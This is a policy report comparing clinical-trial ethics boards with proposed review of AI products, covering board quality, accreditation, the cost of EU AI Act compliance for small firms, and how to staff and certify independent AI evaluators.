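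Researchers know least about the boards that review the most drug trials. A board's refusal to take part in research is not evidence that its reviews are poor. Advarra said in Relias Media's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions* that it had participated in NIH-funded research on single IRBs.

The evidence on academic boards is not especially reassuring. Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* describes a study of recorded meetings in which members did not always discuss every criterion for approval. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members and found that some members wanted to help the researchers under review, while others were competing with them. Members often decided for themselves whether to step aside. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members in which a quarter of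 those with a conflict of interest had voted on a study affected by it.

Inspection results look slightly worse for independent boards. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of these boards, compared with 4% of inspections overall. But the FDA inspected relatively few independent boards, and a failed inspection may mean only that the paperwork was poor.

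Four of the five affiliated boards in GAO's sample routinely visited research sites or had colleagues do so, compared with two of the six independent boards. But none of those four affiliated boards made routine visits when reviewing a study for another institution, so distance from the site may explain the difference better than ownership.

### The arguments over commercial boards

*Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott, 2006) sets out most of the arguments that people still use. Emanuel, a bioethicist, argued that boards should be judged by the quality of their reviews, and that nobody had shown commercial boards to be worse. University boards have conflicts of interest too, because they judge colleagues whose studies bring in money and prestige. He also noted that federal regulators had suspended research at Johns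 Hopkins, Duke and other universities but had never suspended a commercial board.

Shamoo and Woeckner (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, replied that this last point was misleading because OHRP regulates institutions, not boards. Emanuel had also claimed that OHRP called on Western IRB to re-review studies at suspended universities, but Shamoo and Woeckner learned from OHRP's director that it never had. These corrections don't refute Emanuel's main point, but the regulatory record supports commercial boards much less than he suggested.

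Commercial boards do have advantages. They have trained, full-time staff, and a single board can give every site in a trial the same decision, though Rosenfeld warns that a board can be consistently wrong. He also credits commercial boards with improving administration at other boards, because researchers came to expect better service.

Lemmens and Elliott's central objection was that the company seeking approval pays the board and can choose a different one next time. Their example was SFBC, a contractor that ran drug trials. A board owned by the wife of an SFBC vice-president had approved some of those trials. Emanuel replied that a few scandals are little evidence about the large commercial boards. Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in a later reply in *Research Ethics Boards*, granted that academic committees also have conflicts of interest, but argued that a client relationship is particularly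 dangerous when weak rules let companies shop for a board.

Private equity investment in review boards has intensified this dispute. Most of GAO's experts worried that emphasizing profit or speed might make boards less attentive to harm, though one thought the investment had paid for well-trained staff whose reviews people trust. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a brief from the US philanthropy Arnold Ventures, calls for federal performance standards that cover the protection of participants. These concerns are about incentives, and nobody has measured whether reviews became worse after a takeover.

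Critics also argue that a distant board doesn't know the hospital, its staff or the local population. Academic boards face the same problem when they review for other sites. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a network in which academic boards have reviewed more than 70 multi-site studies. The paper recommends a standard way to collect local information from each site and a clear division of duties between the board and the institution. A central reviewer can learn about local conditions this way, but relies on what the site reports.

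#### Non-profit boards

Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Stephen Rosenfeld have proposed a compromise, which Penn Medicine summarises as non-profit boards that are independent of research institutions but work in a businesslike way. In Rosenfeld's slides (2019), the board would owe its duty to research subjects, support itself financially and experiment with better methods of review.

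A non-profit board would have no investors to satisfy, but if it had to support itself it would still need clients, and a drug company could take its business elsewhere. After a scandal over drug trials on asylum seekers, the Swiss authorities in Basel gave approved boards exclusive jurisdiction, so companies could no longer choose a lenient one. They approved no commercial boards. Switzerland's highest court upheld the rules. Emanuel had also proposed regional ethics organisations, so both sides of the 2006 debate were open to replacing the market with a public structure.

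### Why nobody knows how well review works

According to Fernandez Lynch (2024), in *Defining and Advancing IRB Quality & Effectiveness*, doctors are supposed to test a treatment and then adopt it if it works, while policymakers more often respond to a scandal with a plausible solution and collect data later, if at all. Ethics review was introduced in this second way, and because nearly all clinical trials now go through it, researchers have no unreviewed trials for comparison.

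The number of injuries in a study doesn't show whether the board that approved it made a mistake. From 2004 to 2009, doctors at 22 US sites compared two levels of oxygen for premature babies, both within the medical guidelines of the time. The babies who received less oxygen had less eye disease, but significantly more of them died. These results led paediatricians to improve their guidelines. After the trial, the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) faulted the consent form that the lead university's board had approved, because it left out foreseeable risks. The deaths alone would not have revealed that omission.

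GAO and the speakers at a 2024 meeting, summarised in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), considered several partial measures:

| Measure | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | Administrative delays | A board may be fast because it misses problems |
| Inspection of records | Missing procedures or members | A board can follow the rules and still decide badly |
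| Harm to participants | Studies that went wrong | Chance and researchers' mistakes also affect harm |
| Survey of participants | Confusing consent forms | Participants may blame the board for the researchers' errors, or the reverse |
| Observation of meetings | Which risks members discuss, and who speaks | Observers see only a few meetings |
| Mock studies with known flaws | Whether members notice the flaws | A board that finds planted flaws may miss others |

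Existing tools for assessing ethics boards tend to measure what is easy to record. Abdirisak's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* reports an analysis of ten such tools, eight of which had no way to assess what happened to participants.

Mock studies seem the most promising of these measures. GAO's undercover test was a crude version, and it revealed a difference between three boards that was not apparent from their registrations. Boards would need to agree to such tests in advance without being told which application was fake.

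### What accreditation adds

The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP) is the only active accreditor in this field in the United States. When GAO reported, AAHRPP had accredited about 200 US organisations, including all the major independent boards. Accreditation is voluntary. The initial fee ranged from about $13,000 to $91,000, depending on the number of studies, and annual fees ranged from about $6,000 to $28,000.

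An applicant first checks its own policies against AAHRPP's standards, which go beyond federal rules. Trained peers then visit to read documents and interview staff. They examine how the organisation manages conflicts of interest, trains its members, checks the quality of its work and shares information with the board. A council decides whether to accredit the applicant. AAHRPP says its visitors look at practice as well as policy. But some experts and officials told GAO that the process concentrates on paperwork and doesn't include auditing boards' meetings or decisions, or talking to research participants.

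Nobody has shown that accredited boards protect people better than unaccredited ones. FDA and OHRP officials told GAO that they knew of no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality. In AAHRPP's own survey, 73% of respondents thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. But only 103 of the 253 administrators it approached replied, and they had good reason to believe accreditation was worthwhile, because their organisations had all chosen it and paid for it.

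The University of California and Stanford created a newer programme, CARE-Q, which sends peers to observe board meetings as well as check policies and interview staff. It is cheaper and comes closer to judging boards' decisions, but the reviewers observe a board for only a short period and do not study participants' experience.

### Which lessons apply to AI

The clearest lesson is that someone must check the entries on an official list of reviewers. Otherwise an AI developer could rely on a reviewer as fictitious as GAO's board, and the official number would make that reviewer look more credible. AI reviewers are likely to compete on speed too, because a delayed launch costs a software company money just as a delayed trial costs a drug company. Developers should have to tell each new reviewer about any earlier refusal, so that they can't quietly try one body after another.

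Review bodies for AI should also agree to outside study from the start. Researchers asked to observe IRBs only after the largest ones had become powerful companies with little to gain from taking part. A public authority or a large customer could require each body to agree, before it wins its first contract, to accept observers and occasional mock projects.

Other parts of the medical experience apply less well to AI. Rosenfeld notes that independent boards built their reputation largely on routine trials whose risks doctors already understood. AI reviewers will more often face products with no close precedent, so they may not match the boards' speed without reviewing less carefully. Rosenfeld argues that boards should openly explain their decisions on novel research, a practice that would also help AI reviewers build up precedents.

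A review board's refusal also has less force in AI. A drug company needs a trial to get its product on the market and can't run one without a board's approval, whereas most AI developers outside China can stop paying for reviews.

The greatest difference is that much AI work, such as the hiring tool, has no defined participants. The tool's reviewer can't rely on consent forms or on the reports of serious problems that medical researchers must send their boards. The reviewer would need other evidence, such as rejection rates by age and sex and a record of applicants' complaints. The developer would have to start collecting that evidence at launch, because many rejected applicants will be impossible to trace by the first follow-up review.

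## What review costs smaller developers

Nearly every part of a review costs money, including collecting evidence after launch. The reviewer's fee is the most visible cost but often not the largest. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $1 million sends its hiring tool to an outside ethics body for the first time. The figures below are invented, but the types of cost are realistic.

| Part of the cost | What the company pays for | Example |
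|---|---|---|
| Preparing papers | Staff describe the data, run tests and write the risk assessment | $15,000 |
| Reviewers | The outside body's fee, or the time of an internal committee | $12,000 |
| Changes to the product | Engineers retrain the tool so that it stops penalising career gaps | $18,000 |
| Delay | Customers start paying some weeks later | $10,000 |
| Repeat review | The reviewers check the tool again after a year | $5,000 |
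| Total | | $60,000 |

For this company, $60,000 is 6% of annual revenue. A competitor earning $100 million would spend 0.06% on the same review. The competitor's tool may be more complicated, but even a review three times as expensive would take less than 0.2% of its revenue. Much of the work depends on what the tool does. The risk assessment has to cover career gaps and older applicants whether ten employers use the tool or ten thousand.

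A careful company would spend some of the $60,000 even without a review, because it would test for bias and fix what it found. Any estimate of the cost of review therefore depends on how much of this work the estimator thinks a firm would have done without being asked.

### When an internal committee is cheaper

A developer that expects many reviews could set up its own committee. The committee has a fixed yearly cost, F, for staff, training and procedures, which the company pays even in a year without projects. Each internal review costs a further amount, v, mostly for the members' time. An outside body charges a fee, p, for each review. With n reviews a year, the committee costs F + vn and the outside body costs pn, so the committee is cheaper when:

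```
n > F / (p − v)
```

For example, if an internal committee has a fixed cost of $200,000 a year plus $2,000 per review, and an outside body charges $12,000 per review, the two options cost the same at 200,000 / 10,000, or 20 reviews a year. A company with five reviews a year would pay $210,000 for its own committee or $60,000 for outside review. With 40 reviews, the committee would cost $280,000 and outside review $480,000.

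The result is sensitive to the fee. If the outside body charged $7,000, the company would need more than 40 reviews a year to justify a committee. Repeat reviews also count towards the total, although they usually take less time than first reviews.

The formula leaves out the cost of preparing papers, which is about the same either way. It also leaves out speed, expertise and independence. A committee that saves a month on every launch could be worthwhile with far fewer than 20 reviews. One that approves a harmful project to please management could cost far more than it saves. F is also only roughly fixed, because a committee with 100 cases a year needs more staff than one with 20.

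### What compliance with the EU AI Act might cost

The most detailed cost estimates are for complying with the EU's AI Act, which sets its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems such as hiring tools. Checking a product against the Act is closer to an audit than to an ethics review, but the developer has to prepare many of the same documents.

Many of the figures in circulation come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out in late 2020. The study assumes an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. It estimates that meeting the proposed requirements, which include documenting training data and testing accuracy, would take 343 hours of work at €32 an hour. Extra staff, security tests and data bring the total to €29,277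 a year, or 17% of the development cost. The share falls to 11% for firms that already do some of the work.

An assessment by a notified body, an assessor that a public authority has designated, would be an additional cost. Assessors of medical devices charged about €400 an hour to review documents and €300 for an on-site audit. From these rates, the researchers estimated that a new assessment would cost €23,000, including €18,200 for the assessor. If a product already needed an outside assessment under another law, adding AI would cost €16,800. For comparison, a quick French certificate for IT security cost €25,000 to €35,000 and took around three months, and a Dutch one cost €40,000 on average.

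The largest costs are for a quality management system, the procedures and records a company uses to control its development work. A firm of 100 people without one would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get one product assessed, and then €71,400 a year, mostly for a full-time employee to maintain it. For a firm of 50, the first year would cost €216,000 to €319,000 in total.

The study's formula gives a cost of about €179,000 to €256,000 for a firm of twelve, like the one with the companion app. That is €15,000 to €21,000 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 at a firm of 100. However, the researchers assumed this pattern rather than measuring it. They treated half of most set-up costs as fixed and assigned even the smallest firm a full-time employee for oversight. A firm of twelve would more likely add oversight to an existing employee's duties.

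The estimates for quality systems came mainly from one expert at Philips with medical device experience. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the researchers' workshop thought these were the most realistic figures. Most experts at the workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and they suspected that testing would cost more too. But the final Act lets developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, do their own assessments, so many will not pay a notified body.

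The researchers did not estimate the cost of delay. At the study's figure of €62,400 a year for a full-time employee, a firm of twelve people would spend about €123,000 on wages during a 60-day wait. Staff could keep improving the product in that time, so the firm would not lose the full amount, but losing a third of it would still cost more than the €23,000 assessment.

### The dispute over the totals

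*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson) describes as a US lobbyist.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all spending on AI. That figure was meant only for high-risk systems, which CEPS had assumed to be 10% of the total, and only for firms that were not already doing any of the required work. CEPS is clearly right on this point, and with both corrections the study's upper estimate of compliance costs in 2025 falls from €11.4 billion to €726 million.

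CEPS's other main objection, that Mueller's upper figure is too high, is weaker. Mueller had also written that a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. But CEPS's own study gives a maximum of €401,450 for a 100-person firm in its first year, if the firm has no quality system. Mueller's figure is a fair worst case but a poor guide to what most firms would pay.

According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that counting the cost of the quality system would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had one. That may be true of medical device makers, but a start-up that has never sold a regulated product probably has to build one from scratch.

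People also disagree about how many firms the high-risk rules affect. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, and Ireland's Department of Enterprise, in *AI Act* (2025), cited the Commission's conclusion that the Act would not affect most small firms. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) used a language model and legal reviewers to classify 628 German AI start-ups from their public descriptions. Of the 559 it could classify, 142 (about 25%) had at least one high-risk use. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which covered 113 start-ups, put the share of high-risk systems at 33% to 50%.

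The German figure cannot be compared directly with the Commission's, because a start-up with one high-risk use and five harmless ones counts as high-risk. Even so, about three quarters of the start-ups avoid the most expensive duties, though the rest are too many to treat as exceptions.

#### Recent industry figures

Newer estimates are often less independent than they look. ACT (2025), a trade group for small software companies, used the EU study's 17.22% to argue against US state laws. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) attributes a figure of about 17% to "industry estimates".

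In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, puts the initial cost for a firm of 50 at €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. The lower figure is the top of the EU study's range. The upper figure seems to be the sum of three figures from a 2025 study by the German AI Association: €300,000 for yearly operations, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. If so, the estimate wrongly includes a yearly cost in the initial cost, even though it also lists yearly costs separately.

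*Making digital regulation work* describes what is apparently the same study, by the German association and the General Catalyst Institute. The researchers interviewed 23 AI providers and estimated that small firms would pay at least about €200,000 a year to follow the Act's technical standards. They expected around 35 standards, each of which could take six to 12 months to put into practice. Providers know best which tasks take up their time, but they have a reason to estimate high when they want a rule changed.

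Bonefeld-Dahl also describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements. If the camera worked, abandoning it was a loss. But a camera that mistakes a crouching worker for a fox could kill somebody, so an outside check would have been reasonable.

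### What the EU changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. It acknowledges that compliance had become more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards were late. According to ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring tools now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys start on 2 August 2028. Transparency duties, which would cover the companion app, mostly kept their start date of 2 August 2026.

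The regulation also gives smaller firms several reliefs:

- Small and medium-sized firms can submit simplified technical documentation on a special form, which notified bodies must accept. So can "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover under €150 million.
- A firm's quality system can be proportionate to its size. Small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked companies may simplify parts of it further, an option that previously existed only for firms with fewer than ten employees.
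- A planned EU-level sandbox, in which developers can test some kinds of AI system under supervision, must give smaller firms priority.

ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* adds that fines for eligible small firms are capped. The relief for quality systems could save the most, because these systems account for most of the estimated cost. How much it saves depends on guidelines the Commission has to write. Firms must still provide the same level of protection.

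The German AI Association (2026) welcomed the changes and cited a Commission projection of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029. ACT is more cautious, pointing out that a later deadline does not make compliance cheaper and that there may still be too few assessors by December 2027. The extra time could save money if the standards are ready early enough, since firms would no longer have to pay consultants to guess what the law requires.

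### Ways to reduce the burden

Each way of making review cheaper for small developers has a price of its own.

| Measure | What a small firm saves | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | The whole cost | Review of small firms with dangerous products |
| Simplified procedure | Some paperwork and reviewers' time | Detail that might have revealed a problem |
| Shared committee | Most of the fixed cost | Some confidentiality and close knowledge of each firm |
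| Reduced fee | Part of the reviewer's charge | Money that somebody else has to provide |
| Mutual recognition | The second and later reviews | The chance that another reviewer catches a mistake |
| One report for several laws | Repeated paperwork | Evidence that closely fits each law |

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers of frontier AI with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For a company of that size, $1 million in compliance costs would be less than 0.2% of revenue. The revenue threshold makes sense for dangers that come mainly from models only rich companies can build, but it would be a bad rule for companion apps, because a firm with twelve employees can harm many lonely people before it earns $500 million.

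California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related objection when he vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he complained that the bill based strict standards on a model's size without properly considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting. China's simplified procedure, by contrast, depends on a project's risk, not the developer's size.

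Small firms can pass the break-even point by sharing a committee. Five firms that each need five reviews a year have 25 between them. With the illustrative figures above, each review would cost $10,000 instead of $12,000, saving every firm $10,000 a year. Participants in the European Commission study's workshop suggested a similar arrangement for sharing the cost of quality systems. The committee would have to protect each firm's secrets, and nobody should review a direct competitor of their employer.

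Reducing the assessor's fee lowers a small developer's total cost only modestly. In the EU study, compliance work and a new assessment together cost about €52,000 for one product, excluding any quality system. Halving the assessor's €18,200 fee would save €9,100, or about 17%. The firm would still have to prepare its papers and wait for the decision. According to workshop participants, Singapore subsidises testing for small firms. A levy that rises with a developer's revenue is another possible source of money.

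Mutual recognition saves more for a company that works in several jurisdictions. If three jurisdictions each required a $12,000 review, the company would pay $36,000. If the second and third accepted the first one's decision, it would pay $12,000. China's rules allow partners in a joint project to recognise each other's review decisions. A report for the European Parliament encourages EU regulators to recognise one another's impact assessments (Morgan Lewis, *EU Parliament Publishes Report on Interaction Between EU Digital Regulations*, 2025).

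But if standards differ, developers will go to the most lenient reviewer first and use its approval everywhere else. A safer version would have the second reviewer accept the first one's test results but decide for itself whether the use is acceptable.

Organisations can sometimes reuse a report written for another requirement. California's 2026 law on independent verification organisations requires the state to accept, where practicable, reports written for substantially similar requirements if they also meet the law's own (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the amended EU AI Act, organisations that use AI can copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment into their fundamental rights assessment. For a hiring tool, one description of the data could serve both assessments, but a good section on data security would not show whether the tool treats older women fairly.

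### The objection that state laws fragment the rules

A small developer with customers across the United States may have to follow several sets of rules, each with its own fixed costs. In January 2026 Fortune described a hiring tool that would have to meet California's requirements on records and bias testing, Colorado's on impact assessments and New York City's on independent bias audits. BSA, a software trade association, opposed California's two 2026 laws on AI auditors, arguing that the state should build on national and international work rather than "create a separate regime that adds fragmentation" (MLex, 2026).

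Many small firms share the worry. IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025) says the US Chamber of Commerce surveyed 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees in June 2025. According to CIO Dive, 65% were concerned about compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws on privacy, technology and AI, up 14 percentage points from 2024. The Chamber lobbies for business, and most of the firms surveyed probably use AI rather than develop it. The survey also measured concern about costs, not actual spending. The Chamber still used the survey in its June 2026 testimony to Congress, according to TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption*.

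The usual reply is that states act because Congress has not. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that federal efforts to override state laws were unlikely to deter them. OpenAI would prefer federal requirements but supported the California laws in their absence. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have overridden some new state duties. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that by early December none of the three main federal proposals had passed, and none, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. Developers may therefore wait a long time for a single national rule.

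The objection is also stronger against state rules in general than against SB 813, which does not require developers to hire a verifier and directs the state to align its criteria with existing standards. A small firm can ignore the scheme unless customers start asking for a verified report.

The nearly $16,000 a year that Fortune says small firms in California pay is for privacy and cybersecurity rules, not AI review. Waits under China's rules can also differ between provinces, although Fortune contrasts American firms with Chinese ones that work under a unified national framework.

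### Whether review rules favour large companies

Fortune goes further and argues that state rules favor the large companies they are supposed to control, which have compliance departments bigger than whole start-ups. The illustrative figures partly support this, since a company with 100 reviews a year pays $4,000 for each one, while a small firm pays an outside body $12,000.

Large companies can also influence the rules. *Making digital regulation work* reports that multinationals dominate the committees that write the EU's technical standards, and that start-ups have much less influence there. A large company spends little to follow a standard based on how it already works.

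Some small firms may leave the market. People interviewed for the European Commission study said they might avoid regulated AI altogether, and in the Hub France IA survey, 16% of start-ups were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. These answers date from before the Act was final, and firms that say they might relocate won't necessarily do so.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported both the California laws and the audit duty that Illinois imposed on large frontier developers in 2026. The Illinois law leaves small developers alone, which weakens any criticism that the two companies were trying to keep out competitors. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, is concerned about an indirect effect of New York's RAISE Act, S&P Global reports. By regulating the models start-ups rely on, the act could make it harder for them to build products. That could happen, but a company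 with over $500 million in revenue can spread the cost of a safety framework across many customers.

The study of German start-ups found no difference in private funding between high-risk and other firms. This is only weak evidence that the rules do no harm, since investors may not yet have accounted for duties that begin in late 2027.

Outside review can also help small competitors, just as independent boards helped doctors in private practice run drug trials. A small AI developer may gain more from the approval of a respected outside board than a famous company would, because a hospital that has never heard of the developer has little else to judge it by.

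Rules are most likely to favour large companies if they require the same committee and paperwork from everyone, and much less likely to if small firms can share reviewers or reuse reports. Researchers will be able to test this better in the EU after December 2027, by checking whether fewer new firms start making hiring tools than before and whether the same happens outside the EU.

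## Staffing an independent review body

An outside review body is most useful to a small developer if it has the specialists the developer can't afford to employ. Which specialists it needs depends on the questions it must answer. Suppose a company with 20 employees has built a maths tutor for pupils aged 11 to 14, using another developer's language model. Pupils type in questions and get hints. The tutor stores the conversations and sends teachers a weekly report on each pupil's progress and motivation.

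| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| How often are the tutor's explanations wrong, and is it worse for pupils who write in a second language? | A machine learning specialist who has tested language models |
| Can pupils get harmful material out of it, and could an outsider read their conversations? | A security tester |
| May the school give pupils' work to the company, and may the company train on it? | A lawyer who knows data protection and education law |
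| Should software rate a child's motivation at all? Do gains for most pupils justify harm to a few? | An ethicist |
| Do pupils learn more maths, or only finish their homework sooner? | A maths teacher, with an education researcher to judge the trial |
| Would pupils confide in the tutor? Can a family refuse it without the child falling behind? | Pupils and parents |

Some problems appear only when reviewers compare their findings. The security tester might report that teachers can read every conversation, which is what the company intended. A parent might then point out that a pupil who mentions trouble at home doesn't expect a teacher to see it.

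Kalkar and colleagues use a similar tutor as an example and argue that its reviewer needs recognised competence in both AI and education. They also cite a testing framework by their co-author Gabriella Waters, which calls for test teams that include people with disabilities and for trials in the places where people will use the product. For the tutor, that could mean watching a dyslexic pupil use it at home.

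*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) gives a shorter list, based on interviews with 15 professionals who worked on AI audits, evaluations, standards or training. They broadly agreed that people who check AI systems need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each. Their list describes a general profession, so it leaves out the teacher and the parents, who know the most about how pupils will use the tutor.

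### Who votes, who advises and who does the daily work

The people who vote on the tutor have to weigh all the answers together. A reasonable panel would have seven voting members: the machine learning specialist, the lawyer, the ethicist, the teacher, the education researcher and two lay members who speak for families. The security tester and an accessibility expert could advise without a vote, because each answers a narrower question. If security is the main doubt, the panel could give the tester a vote on that issue. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests this option. The company's engineers should answer questions but not vote.

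The voting rule matters too. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to act if its decisions require a very large majority or high attendance. A deadlocked panel would keep the tutor out of schools if the launch requires its approval, but wouldn't stop the launch if it can only object.

Members with other jobs can't do all of this work in meetings. Full-time staff would check the application for gaps, repeat some of the company's tests, arrange a demonstration and collect the members' declarations of interest. After a decision, they would read complaints from schools and check that the company has met the conditions. Axon's former ethics board met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between. That might be enough to comment on a company's general policy, but an AI tutor can change several times between meetings.

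The number of staff depends mostly on how deep the reviews go. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's October assessment of Anthropic included about 15 interviews and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or more than 27 weeks of staff time. A body that carried out 40 such assessments a year would need about 25 full-time evaluators, if each worked 44 weeks. If reviews of the tutor and similar products took three weeks of staff time each, three people could complete 40 a year.

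### The supply of reviewers

Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on Groves and colleagues, write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire. There seems to be no published count, so the pool's size is hard to estimate.

Several leaders in the field have ties to AI developers or to other evaluators. AVERI, the institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, opened in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI (*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces similar links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The chief executive of Guidelight, a member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

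People who have worked at a large AI company know where to look for problems, which is a good reason to hire some of them, but they may all look in the same places. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva raise this concern in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026). In Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the argument, shared social circles and similar views about AI risks could produce an ideological "monoculture". Reviewers from that background might test carefully whether the maths tutor could help someone build a weapon but never ask whether its hints discourage weaker pupils.

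Nobody appears to have measured how much a shared outlook changes reviewers' findings. It doesn't necessarily make them lenient, since METR has close ties to the AI companies and still found a serious flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. The concern that it influences which risks reviewers choose to examine is more convincing, and a review body can reduce that influence by recruiting from other fields.

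For a product like the tutor, most panel members are not especially hard to find, because many teachers and lawyers could learn enough about AI to serve. The hardest person to find is probably someone who can test a language model properly. Staffing is harder in poorer countries. Partnership on AI (2026) lists highly specialised staff among the things that make checking AI systems expensive, and describes the challenges in these countries as acute. Few people in Africa can probably practise such work, since only 5% of the continent's AI talent has adequate computing power, according to a United Nations figure cited by Adan and colleagues.

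Pay probably makes recruitment harder. The public figures are old and concern board members, so they don't indicate what a review body would have to offer a full-time tester who could work for a large AI company instead. Axon paid members of its former board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 a year for a member who attended the usual two. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earned six-figure sums for part-time work.

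Several small bodies could share one tester. Kalkar and her co-authors would let a body that lacks some of the necessary expertise form a consortium or hire specialist subcontractors, as long as one organisation remains accountable for the whole review.

### How reviewers can show their competence

A degree in computer science doesn't show that someone can review an AI tutor for schools. Kalkar and colleagues propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, modelled on the AI governance certificate of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Reviewers could add certificates for a sector or region. Groves and colleagues also recommend separate tracks, because reviewing finance systems takes different skills from reviewing social media. The tutor's reviewers might all hold a general certificate, and those who need it could add one in education.

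Certificates should expire. The IAPP requires holders of one of its privacy certificates to renew it every two years. Two years may be too long for people who test AI models, since Kalkar et al. report that leading developers release models about two months apart on average. A short yearly update on testing methods and a less frequent full examination would probably work better.

New reviewers should work on several real cases under supervision, because an examination can't show how they behave when a company's engineer gives a confident but incomplete answer. They could write down their conclusions before seeing their supervisor's, so the supervisor can tell what they would have missed alone.

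The people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted certification but disagreed about who should provide it, and some warned that it might not make reviewers' work more consistent or effective. Kalkar and her co-authors want a review body's official status to depend on its staff's certificates. They acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, so requiring certificates now would leave no one eligible.

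#### Tests with known flaws

Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests to check how well their practitioners carry out analyses. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar tests for AI evaluators, run by an accredited outside provider under an international standard for such schemes. Where possible, the provider would hide the test cases among ordinary work, because evaluators may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

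For the maths tutor, the test provider could write a realistic application and plant several faults in it. These could include testing the tutor on questions that were also in its training data, or leaving pupils who write in a second language out of the accuracy figures. Some applications should contain no planted faults, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

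Short tests give only a rough idea of a reviewer's ability. If a reviewer finds eight of ten planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the share they would find in the long run is about 44% to 97%. One test can identify a reviewer who misses nearly everything, but a review body would need results from many cases to tell a good reviewer from an average one.

The comparison with forensic science also has limits. Someone who prepares a fingerprint test knows which finger made the print. The question of whether software should rate a child's motivation has no known correct answer, so a test can check only that reviewers notice the question and give reasons for their view. Kalkar and colleagues add that a reviewer can correctly apply a poor method. If the standard test of tutoring software measures how quickly pupils finish their homework, a competent reviewer will still learn little about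 whether they understand it.

### Conflicts of interest

A reviewer with a conflict of interest can declare it, join the discussion without voting, or withdraw from the case. The review body has to decide which response each kind of conflict requires. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluation, has rules on this. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares these rules with conflict rules in medicine and scientific publishing and finds several gaps.

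Shareholdings are the simplest case. The guidance that Kalkar and colleagues take from AEF-1 bars evaluators from working on a company if they or their immediate family directly own part of it. Anthropic also expects its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The same rule should cover shares in a competitor, because a reviewer who owns part of a rival tutor could profit from a refusal. AEF-1 is less strict about competitors. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not rule out the assessment on that ground.

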